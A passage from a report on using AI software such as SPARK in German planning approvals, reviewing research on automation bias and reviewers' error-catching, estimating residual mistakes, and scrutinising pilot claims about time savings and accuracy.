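*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement of how wrong suggestions affect professionals. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules; 31 worked alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. They chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across caseworkers.

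Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with the best chatbots 76%. On the 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion, seeing one lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38%. The drop was largest on easy questions. Three quarters of unaided caseworkers got those right, and a wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds.

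The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and this rate did not depend noticeably on quality. But they had been asked not to look anything up, and they advise applicants rather than decide cases. An official who consults the file and the statute can do better.

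Reviewers did much better in an experiment that let them check the AI's work. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases in which the debtor never responds. Court staff have to check whether the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements, for instance whether the last payment is recent enough for the claim to be valid. Much like SPARK, the software in the experiment assesses each requirement separately and cites the passages it relies on.

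After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed twelve cases each, about half of them with the assistant. With it, they were about five percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The gains were largest where they had to search many pages for a date, an amount or an address. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The assistant alone was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, and students using it usually did slightly better.

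These requirements resemble the checks in a bound decision. None of them involves choosing between two lawful outcomes, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice that a motorway approval gave an interest the wrong weight. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff have about four.

#### Plausible mistakes

Mistakes are harder to catch when a legal question has several plausible answers. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the right legal provision. One group of 150 saw a single AI recommendation with a short justification, another 150 saw AI arguments for and against several provisions with none preselected, and the remaining 150 had no AI. Each participant with AI received correct help on one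 illegal post and wrong help on another.

When the AI was wrong, 46% of participants who saw a single recommendation chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on several provisions. The researchers had made the argument for the wrong provision stronger than the others. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well. Participants who weighed the arguments took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

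The most harmful mistakes were those closest to the correct answer, such as suggesting incitement to commit crimes instead of incitement to hatred. Completely irrelevant suggestions did the least damage. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so the percentages probably do not apply to officials. But nearly correct suggestions are probably the most harmful for officials too, because a neighbouring paragraph of the same statute looks right even to an expert.

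#### Whether expertise protects

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they work on tasks from their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers, paid by the task, on predictions such as whether an offender would reoffend. In studies of experts doing their own kind of work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent.

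Even experts sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing an AI's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a medically relevant threshold. They corrected their own mistake in 29 cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The rate for wrong advice alone must be higher, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right.

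Professionals also miss invented sources. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an American case in which a lawyer filed nonexistent rulings without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later overturned. A planning approval with several hundred citations, written under time pressure, offers at least as many opportunities to miss an invented source.

#### What the draft leaves out

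According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with legal drafting, the only way to find an omitted legal source or fact is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. Omissions may also be more common than invented content. *Flow-by-Flow* quotes figures for AI summaries of clinical records, in which 1.47% of cases contained invented content and 3.45% left something out. An omission can even reverse the meaning of the source when every sentence in the summary is true, for example if the summary reports the water authority's consent but leaves out its condition.

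Officials therefore have to read some of the original documents in full. For a large project they cannot read all of them again, so the authority has to decide which matter most. Objections from people who stand to lose land or a home would be an obvious choice.

### How many mistakes remain

The number of mistakes that survive a review follows from a simple multiplication:

remaining mistakes = number of checks × share the software gets wrong × share of those mistakes the official misses

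Suppose the software runs 200 checks on an application and gets 5% of them wrong, which is ten mistakes. If the official catches 80% of the mistakes, two remain (200 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2). These figures are illustrative and do not describe the accuracy of any German pilot. The table shows the results for other values.

| Software gets wrong | Mistakes in 200 checks | Official catches | Mistakes that remain |
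|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 2 | 0% | 2 |

In the last row, the software makes a fifth of the original number of mistakes, and an official who catches none of them lets through as many as a careful official with the worse software. The two situations are still very different legally, because in the last row nobody has examined the case.

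The calculation leaves out three things. First, officials find the obvious mistakes and miss the plausible ones, so the mistakes that remain are not a random selection. A wrong house number in an annex may be harmless, while a wrong type of area can disturb a family's sleep. Second, officials can change correct results into wrong ones. If they did this to 1% of the 190 correct checks, they would add almost two mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues often saw this happen. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right gave the correct answer only 65% of the time. Finally, the 200 checks do not include those that the software should have made but didn't.

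#### Time pressure

An official who reviews 200 checks in two hours has 36 seconds for each. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took about that long to answer a multiple-choice question, without having to open documents such as a noise report. At that pace, the official has to skip most sources. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports, based on older research in aviation, medicine and the military, that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain.

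*Bias in the Loop* is an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable opinion of AI. This matters for approvals because an official who rejects a drafted paragraph has to write a new one. The evidence on time pressure is more mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts did not give up correct judgements more often when they were short of time, but their mistakes became larger.

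#### Better software, less attentive reviewers

Officials may catch a smaller share of the system's mistakes as it becomes more accurate. An official who has checked a hundred results and found them all correct has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Airport screeners likewise overlook weapons more often when weapons are rare. The mistakes that a better system still makes are also likely to be subtle.

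There is little direct evidence for this with language models. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often in the past were more likely to agree with it again, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, caseworkers with better chatbots did not agree noticeably more often. The test lasted only 45 questions, while an official may use the same system for years. Even if officials miss a larger share of mistakes as the software improves, fewer mistakes get through as long as the error rate falls faster than that share rises.

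### The case against relying on human review

A rule that requires people to review a system might do harm if they often miss its mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues this based on 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by computers, while others stress the official's freedom to disagree or require the human's contribution to be meaningful. Green finds that all of them assume, without examination, that people can do what the policy asks.

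The argument is that policies requiring human oversight do not provide the protection they are meant to, because research shows that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. The false assurance makes it easier for governments to introduce flawed or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official, who often had little chance of noticing. In 2025 Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and tight schedules, according to Hindi's *Green* (2025), a University of Michigan news item.

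Green wants an authority to justify in advance why it should use an algorithm for a particular decision, and to show evidence that the planned human review works. He also wants the public to be able to examine this justification and a democratic body to approve it before the system goes into use. Under his proposal, a German planning authority would have to show how many mistakes its officials found in a test, not just state that an official checks every draft.

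One objection is that much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check when they have to act on them. Officials, however, can compare most of a draft approval with the file, and the law students in Los Angeles did this kind of checking quite well. The objection is convincing for limit values, deadlines and missing documents, but not where the draft says that the interests in favour of the road prevail, because the file cannot prove or disprove that.

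There is also a legal argument for oversight rules, even if they work badly as quality control. A duty to review gives farmers and neighbours something to rely on in court and makes a particular authority answerable. But this argument holds only if the file shows whether anyone reviewed the draft. Otherwise, Green is right that the rule mainly protects the authority.

#### The gap between human and automated decisions

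Ruschemeier and Hondrich examine automation bias under European and German law. They argue that the law separates fully automated decisions from human ones and relies on the human to make the latter fair and correct. If automation bias is real, this reliance is misplaced for many decisions that a person formally makes. An earlier conference paper, *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023), makes a similar point about systems that only support a decision, which can affect many more people because authorities use them so widely.

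FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem* presents a project that proposes verifiability as the minimum requirement for human oversight. Whether people can verify a result depends on how complicated it is to check, the reviewer's ability to check it, and the working conditions. These factors cannot compensate for each other. An experienced noise expert cannot check a result that comes without its inputs, and an official who has ten minutes for 300 pages cannot check a result even if its references are perfect. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, mostly describes how a system must be designed.

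Since the SCHUFA judgment, the legal division between automated and human decisions has been less strict than Ruschemeier and Hondrich's criticism suggests, because a court can treat a system's result as an automated decision if a human relies on it heavily. German judges can also annul a decision if the official who signed it failed to exercise discretion. But both remedies depend on someone suing and on traces in the file, so the criticism remains strong for the many decisions that nobody challenges. The Dutch experiments and the studies of experts show that automation bias is far from universal. That weakens any general presumption that officials merely rubber-stamp the system's results, but it supports asking in each authority whether officials are in a position to verify them.

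### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-supported safeguards change how the software presents its results. References to the exact passage helped the law students, probably because opening a quotation is much quicker than searching 55 pages for it. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, and they reduce this reliance only if checking the output is easy compared with doing the task oneself. A reference to a limit value in a table meets that condition, but a fluent paragraph about why the route through the meadow is preferable does not.

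In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, participants who saw arguments for several options chose the right provision more often. For approvals, this is evidence in favour of discretion guides without a preferred option. However, the participants who saw the arguments did not write better explanations of their choice, so an official could reach the right result and still adopt weak reasons from the draft.

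Officials can also make their own judgement before looking at the AI's suggestion. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces excessive reliance. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked this way but still gave up correct judgements in about 7% of assessments. The method may also make officials more confident in their mistakes. *What's the Difference?* found that people become much more confident in a judgement they have already made when an AI agrees with it, even though the AI may share their mistake. Judging first also uses up most of the time the software saves, so it makes sense for a few decisive questions. Before opening the draft, an official could write down in ten lines which interests matter most and which way the balance seems to go.

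#### Finding out how much officials miss

An authority cannot calculate how many mistakes remain unless it knows what share its officials miss. It could measure this by planting errors in copies of closed files, such as a changed hub height or type of area, and counting how many officials notice. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. Gosciak, Sekwenz and their colleagues used planted errors to measure people's behaviour, but their experiments do not show that the method keeps reviewers alert in daily work. Planting errors in a live procedure would be dangerous, because an overlooked one could end up in a binding permit.

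A second review of randomly chosen decisions finds real mistakes instead of invented ones. In American unemployment offices, federal and state quality teams already examine a random sample of decisions every quarter (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). In a similar audit, Worledge and colleagues examined 188 Los Angeles debt cases that the court had approved without AI. They found that the court should have refused the judgment entirely in 4% of cases and awarded less money in 10%. The second reviewer should start from the application, not the AI's draft, because otherwise both reviewers may miss the same mistake.

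Logging how often officials change suggestions is easy and useful for audits. *GovChat* shows what outsiders can learn from such records. Its compilers used public records requests to obtain 3,216 chatbot conversations of American state and local officials, and found factual errors in some of them. But the rate of changes is a poor measure of diligence, because even a high rate can mean unnecessary editing. In the Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues, all eight participants thought it important to edit the AI's drafts, but quality reviewers did not prefer the results to what the same people wrote alone. Guidance for democratic decision-makers from AlgorithmWatch (2026), a civil society organisation, offers a better approach. It recommends that users treat every chatbot answer as a draft full of decisions they have not made, and that they be able to prove which of those decisions they questioned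 or accepted.

#### Weaker or untested measures

Displaying the AI's uncertainty helps officials catch mistakes only if the stated confidence is accurate. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases of Indian contract law. Meta AI was wrong with high confidence in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. An official who concentrated on the passages marked as doubtful would have missed most such mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues also point out that confidence scores may not improve accuracy if people and the model make similar mistakes. They add that general warnings can reduce trust in correct answers too, which is another argument for warnings about specific weaknesses.

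There is little direct evidence for minimum review times, because none of these experiments compared generous and tight time limits for reviewing a long legal draft. They are still a reasonable precaution, since references are useless to an official who has no time to open them. An authority could plan review hours for each type of file and reduce caseloads to match. Merely blocking the signature button for an hour would achieve little.

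The evidence on training is indirect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point and members of the public identified objects with help from an AI system. When its advice was wrong on an easy task, the predicted probability of following it was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets may differ from the public in many other ways, so this does not prove that their training caused the gap. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, neither years of experience nor frequent use of chatbots made much difference. Training on the mistakes that a particular system tends to make seems more promising than a general course on AI.

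### How junior officials learn to judge

All these safeguards depend on the official being able to do the work without the software. Today's experienced officials learned to do it by reading bad noise reports and writing decisions that a superior returned with many corrections. New officials who only review drafts from the start get much less of this practice, and may learn what a good approval looks like without learning how to notice that a survey took place in an unusually cold week.

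According to *Trusting the Tool*, people who get fluent help from a language model believe they have understood a great deal but learn the least. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a committee of judges assessed model answers to the Polish exam for members of the board that hears procurement appeals. The best answer looked much like a real ruling but contained serious legal errors, and the committee worried that such "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers. Newer models make far fewer of these errors, but the ones they make are just as well written.

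Experienced people can lose skills too. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres who had begun to use AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths about 28% of the time before the centres introduced it and about 22% of the time afterwards. The comparison was observational, so other changes may have contributed. No comparable figures seem to exist for officials who write legal decisions.

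On the other hand, AI can help weaker staff do better work immediately. In Colorado, two of the eight adjudicators said that the system often pointed them to topics they would have missed. Quality reviewers clearly preferred the other adjudicators' drafts to theirs when the system wasn't used, but the difference disappeared when it was. The sample is very small, and better drafts do not mean that the two learned anything. The developers had trained the system on the work of the office's most experienced adjudicators. If an authority stopped developing such experts, it would eventually have neither good examples for the software nor anyone able to judge its results.

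Authorities could set aside some cases, such as one wind farm application in five, for junior officials to establish the facts and write the first draft themselves. The officials would then compare their draft with the software's and discuss the differences with a senior colleague. They could also attend site visits and discussion meetings to hear directly from the people concerned about matters such as a spring or lost pasture. All this takes time that understaffed authorities hope to save with AI, and managers facing deadlines will be tempted to cancel this work first.

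## What the pilots have shown about speed and accuracy

Authorities will have time for careful reviews and practice cases for junior staff only if the software saves more time than these take. The federal government has promised large time savings. In its requirements for SPARK, the digital ministry (BMDS) asked for software that cuts processing times by more than 50% without lowering quality, according to its March 2026 slides. Early in 2026 Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, spoke of speeding procedures up by 80%. In June, when the ministry released the complete SPARK Workflow, it announced that the software halves approval times for large infrastructure projects, according to dpa-AFX's *KI soll Behörden deutlich schneller machen*.

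The requirement and the announcement refer to different measures of time. Processing time usually means the time officials spend working on a file. Approval time runs from the application to the decision, including the months in which the authority waits for others. An authority could halve its processing time and still issue approvals only slightly earlier.

### SPARK's three pilots

Hamburg, which connected SPARK to its planning platform in November 2025, is furthest along. North Rhine-Westphalia planned to finish the move to its own platform by 1 April 2026. At the Federal Trunk Road Authority, the developers were still building and adapting the software in March, and the ministry was still looking for a company to run the platform where other authorities could use the software.

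In the March slides, the ministry listed "proof of real acceleration" as one of three goals for 2026. It wanted to use three to five pilot procedures to learn where AI helps, where it does not, and what is missing. Less than three months later, the June announcement presented the acceleration as a fact. None of the three pilots seems to have published a measured result since.

The developers' accounts do not supply the missing evidence. Capgemini (2026) writes that planning and approval procedures often overran their statutory deadlines by more than six months. It lists "clear" acceleration and shorter handling times among its results but gives no figures for either. PwC Legal called SPARK Workflow production-ready software on 3 December 2026, though openCode still listed it as beta in November.

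The AfD group's question to the federal government was more precise than the public debate. Rupp and colleagues asked by what percentage SPARK had shortened each completed pilot procedure, how the government would measure success objectively, and how the development costs compared with the working hours saved. They also worried that the work might move into the IT systems instead of decreasing.

The government answered in September that a blanket percentage for the time saved would be "neither reliable nor meaningful", the Deutscher Bundestag reported. This is reasonable, since a single figure would have to cover both a new filter in a paint factory and a motorway. But the same objection applies to the ministry's claim in June, which gave one figure for all large infrastructure projects. It also doesn't explain why the government could not give separate figures for each pilot.

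One likely reason is that there is little to measure yet. A pipeline procedure that began on the day Hamburg connected the software would now have been running for just over a year. The statutory periods alone can take almost eight months, and many procedures last much longer. The pilots could still have measured single steps, such as the time from receiving an application to producing the first list of missing documents.

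The costs are easier to judge. SPARK Workflow had cost €3.28 million by September. Assuming an hour of an official's work costs €70, the software has to save about 47,000 hours to recover that sum, roughly what 29 full-time officials work in a year. Spread over several hundred authorities, the required saving is small, even after adding the cost of connecting the software to each authority's systems and running it. SPARK could therefore be worth its cost even if it falls far short of halving approval times.

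### What Kaufmann wants tested

Stefan Kaufmann, the open-data specialist, objects that SPARK Workflow has no visible quality test. He compares it with a new medicine, for which researchers decide before a trial what effect they expect and then check whether it occurs. For software that examines applications, somebody would first have to define what it should find and how many errors are acceptable. Until then, he considers the promises of 50% or 80% unverifiable.

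He also proposes testing consistency by running one sample application through the system several times, saving the results and comparing them. Small variations add up in a long file. If a model gives the same answer to each of 200 separate checks 99% of the time, a second run will match the first on all 200 in only about 13% of cases (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Most of the differences might be harmless, such as another wording for the same fact. But if the type of residential area changes between runs, an official should know that this result is unstable.

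Kaufmann asks whether one wrong approval or refusal in every hundred applications would be acceptable. He thinks machine evaluation of applications needs complete reliability, though he calls this a political question. No authority meets that standard with human staff. In the Los Angeles audit, the court should have refused or reduced a noticeable share of the debt judgments that people had approved without AI. A fairer test would compare officials using SPARK with officials working without it, on the same files.

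That comparison is also the only way to check whether quality stays the same, as the ministry requires, because that requires knowing how good today's decisions are. In its slides, the ministry promises continuous evaluation of the AI but names no measure of quality. It does not seem to have answered Kaufmann's call for a published test.

Kaufmann prefers structured data and criticises the ministry for choosing language models, which he argues let the administration put off modernising its data. He compares this to a ministry with broken water pipes that accepts cheap workers to carry buckets instead of replacing the pipes. Structured data could also record which of several legal meanings a word like "income" has in a particular form.

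The Infrastructure Future Act requires electronic submission, but scanned PDFs also count as electronic. The government could require structured data for the numbers in a planning file and still use language models for the letters.

### The Agentic AI Hub

The federal government has published pilot figures from another programme, the Agentic AI Hub. In this programme, the BMDS brought startups together with towns and districts that wanted to try out AI agents, software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by itself. Its final report, *Deutschland kann KI*, covers 20 pilots in 19 municipalities from March to May 2026, with products from nine startups.

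None of the pilots concerned planning approvals or industrial plants. AI did not decide a case or automatically produce the decision in any of them, so they provide no evidence on drafting decisions, the last step in SPARK. Officials checked and released the results. One system for housing benefit applications required two people to check each case.

The municipalities and startups supplied the performance figures themselves, and the evaluation added questionnaires and interviews up to 28 May. The ministry describes no comparison group. It also runs the Hub, and wants to bring the successful products to Germany's roughly 11,000 municipalities, so it has an interest in good results. These are the main figures:

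| Product and place | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lector.ai, Neckar-Odenwald district | Answering people who ask which data the authority holds on them | From 2–4 weeks to at most one day |
| myo, four offices in Heinsberg, Cologne and Berlin | Applications for help with care costs | Work on documents from 260 to 180 minutes; total time from 85 to 47 days |
| deepset, Borken district | Sorting documents and checking assets for care applications | Total time down 20%; 76.7% and 60% accuracy |
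| Tucan.ai, Bielefeld | Minutes of meetings | Editing time from 45 to 10 minutes |
| forml, Frankfurt and Düsseldorf | Certificates for subsidised housing | No effect measured; tested with invented data |
| Celonis, Munich | Summaries of files for naturalisation | Savings only simulated |

The ministry argues that the real savings would often be larger than those measured, because many municipal systems lack interfaces and staff had to export files by hand. This is plausible, but the way the ministry chose the pilots raised the measured savings. It selected 20 from almost 600 submissions and preferred towns and startups that were already working together. Such teams are more motivated and better prepared than an average office that receives new software from above.

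The results also depended heavily on the office. Seven municipalities used the same software to draw diagrams of their internal processes. Flensburg produced 264 diagrams and the district of Elbe-Elster produced eight, although the software worked without technical problems in both. If SPARK saves much more time in Hamburg than in Düsseldorf, part of the difference may likewise come from staff and managers.

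According to BMDS, 95% of the municipalities gave high ratings, and officials in 15 of 18 pilots said they felt confident using the software. Satisfaction affects whether people will use it, but is weak evidence that its results are right. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment, for example, could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

The ministry recommends training against automation bias, but its chapter on press work says that its communication strategy "transparently" refuted media criticism on this point. The published figures do not include how often officials accepted a wrong result, so the pilots could not have refuted the concern.

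#### Why the largest savings came from waiting time

The pilots with the largest reported time savings achieved them mainly by removing waiting. In the Neckar-Odenwald district, answering a request for personal data used to involve several offices. Internal waiting took 5 to 15 days and fell to a few minutes, according to the startup and the district. Coordination with other offices had taken four to eight hours and dropped to an hour at most.

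The same pattern is clearer in the care applications. Officials saved 80 minutes of work on each application, but decisions came 38 days earlier. Most of the 85 days had not been working time. The software guides applicants through the form and prepares their documents, so offices ask for missing papers less often, and each avoided request can save weeks.

The figure of 47 days needs caution, however. Even if the pilot began on 1 March, the evaluation closed only 88 days later, on 28 May. An application that took the old average of 85 days could have been finished in time only if it arrived in the first days of March. If the evaluation counted only finished cases, it left out the slowest ones, and the average would have dropped even without AI. The ministry does not explain how it treated open cases. It also reports the same savings of 31% and 45% for all locations, which looks more like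 one pooled estimate than four separate measurements.

#### Accuracy in Borken

The pilot in the district of Borken, in North Rhine-Westphalia, is the most informative because its participants published a result that missed their target. People who cannot pay for their nursing care can apply to the district for help, and officials must then establish what they own. The startup deepset used its open-source software Haystack to do two parts of this work.

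In the first step, the system separated the pages of an application into individual documents, named them and sorted them by type with 76.7% accuracy. In the second step, it extracted financial data for the asset check with 60% accuracy. The target was more than 90%. The ministry concludes that complex procedures need longer testing and training phases than the three months of the pilot.

The source doesn't define a correct result, so the 60% could refer to single values or to whole applications. If it refers to single values, 80 out of 200 would be wrong, and an official who caught 80% of these errors would still miss 16. Software with this accuracy is of little use for making a decision, though it may still help officials find the right page.

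The accuracy figures probably reflect the technology of spring 2026 and three months of preparation more than the limits of what is possible. The ministry does not name the language model, and a newer model or better instructions may produce much better results. Processing an application of 75 pages costs about one dollar, so cost is no obstacle. At the same price per page, a planning file of 10,000 pages would cost about $133, or several times that if the software compares many documents.

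The district reported that, despite the errors, total processing time fell by 20%, and by 35% in the steps the software automated. It is unclear whether these figures include the time officials spent correcting the results.

### From faster steps to faster approvals

The two time savings from Borken belong together. Software can only save time in the steps it affects, so the total saving is a product:

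total saving = share of total time affected × saving in those steps

In Borken, total time fell by 20%, and time spent on the automated steps fell by 35%. The automated steps therefore took up about 57% of the total time before the pilot (0.20 / 0.35), and the software did not affect the other 43%.

By the same formula, if the affected steps take 57% of the total time, the software would have to cut the time for those steps by about 88% (0.50 / 0.57) to halve the total. Borken achieved 35%. If the minister's 80% meant that procedures would take 80% less time, that would be impossible with this share, because even software that did its steps instantly would save only 57%.

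| Share of total time affected | Total saving if those steps take 35% less time | Total saving if they take 80% less time | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 18% | 40% | 50% |
| 57% (Borken) | 20% | 46% | 57% |
| 75% | 26% | 60% | 75% |

Software can halve the total time only if the steps it speeds up make up at least half of it. This is conceivable for processing time in the narrow sense, because officials in an approval authority spend much of their day reading, comparing, sorting and drafting, which are the tasks that SPARK supports.

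AI shortens the total approval time by a smaller percentage than it shortens the authority's own work. Suppose a hypothetical bypass takes 30 months from application to approval. Consulting the public and other authorities takes 4 months, the sponsor needs 11 months to correct plans and carry out additional surveys, and the authority works on the file for 15 months. If AI cut the authority's work by 60%, far more than in Borken, that work would take 6 months and the total would fall to 21 months, a saving of 30%. Halving the total would require eliminating the authority's own work entirely.

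The result depends on these assumptions. In some procedures, files may spend most of the time waiting on an overworked official's desk, so the authority's share of the total time would be higher and AI would help more. The formula is still useful because it shows which number to ask for. A claim that software halves approval times is credible only alongside the share of time that the authority's own work takes, and none of the published accounts of SPARK includes that share.

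#### What could make the saving larger

The strongest argument for larger savings comes from the care applications. Software can shorten steps it does not carry out itself if it prevents them from being repeated. In the bypass example, the sponsor needs 11 months for corrections and surveys. If the authority discovers in the first week, when the consultation is just starting, that the bat survey covers only one side of the valley, the ecologists may still be able to complete it that season. If the authority discovers this in month nine, they may have to wait until the next summer.

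A sponsor could also check its own file before submitting it. SPARK's code is open, so a road company or its consultants could look for contradictions between forty reports without involving the authority. This would improve the file when corrections cost least. However, sponsors could also learn what the authority's software looks for, and might then write reports that pass the check without being any better.

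Such indirect savings have limits. Earlier detection does not make a survey faster, and a contested project will still attract objections that somebody has to answer. AI may also add work, since residents and associations can use it to write more and longer objections.

#### What could make it smaller

Steps in an approval procedure often overlap. Officials can read the noise report during the three months the water authority has to comment. If software cuts that reading from three weeks to a day, the procedure takes just as long because it still has to wait for the water authority. But the official can spend the saved time on another file, which may then move faster.

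Any figure for time saved has to include the time officials spend checking the software's output. An official who needs ten hours to examine an issue and write the passage about it might need one hour to operate the software and five to check its output, a saving of 40%. Cutting the check to one hour would raise the saving to 80%. If an authority reports only the time saved, it will therefore look better the less its officials check.

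Speed and accuracy should appear in the same table. Of the Hub's pilots that used real case files, only Borken published both. The Neckar-Odenwald district reported a 90% saving but no error rate, although sending someone's personal data to the wrong person would be a serious mistake.

### Comparing before and after

Even good records from the SPARK pilots will be hard to interpret, because the Infrastructure Future Act changed the rules for planning approval in July 2026, in the middle of the pilots, and lets authorities apply old and new rules side by side. Comparing approvals before and after the software arrived would not separate its effect from that of the new rules. Approval times for wind turbines also fell 20% in 2025, a drop the government attributes to changes in the law, and the same comparison would have made any software introduced that year look responsible.

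Speed gains are also hard to measure for hydrogen pipelines, because the network is only now being built and there are few earlier approvals to compare with. Roads are little easier, because each section crosses a different landscape and faces different opponents, and a single authority approves few of them in a year. With so few cases, one lawsuit or the discovery of a rare bird can change the average approval time more than software does.

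Permits for industrial plants in North Rhine-Westphalia offer the best conditions for a proper test. Authorities decide on them more often, the procedures are shorter, and each permit is a bound decision, so experts can agree afterwards on the right result. The state could randomly assign incoming applications to officials with and without the software, and record hours worked, days until the decision, and errors found by a second reviewer who has not seen the AI's draft. The Los Angeles experiment with law students shows that such a comparison does not have to be large.

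An authority could start with less effort by running twenty closed applications through SPARK and comparing its list of missing documents and contradictions with what officials found at the time and what courts found later. Within weeks, this would show whether the software detects the gaps that used to cause months of delay, though not how officials behave when given a finished draft. The software has been public since June.
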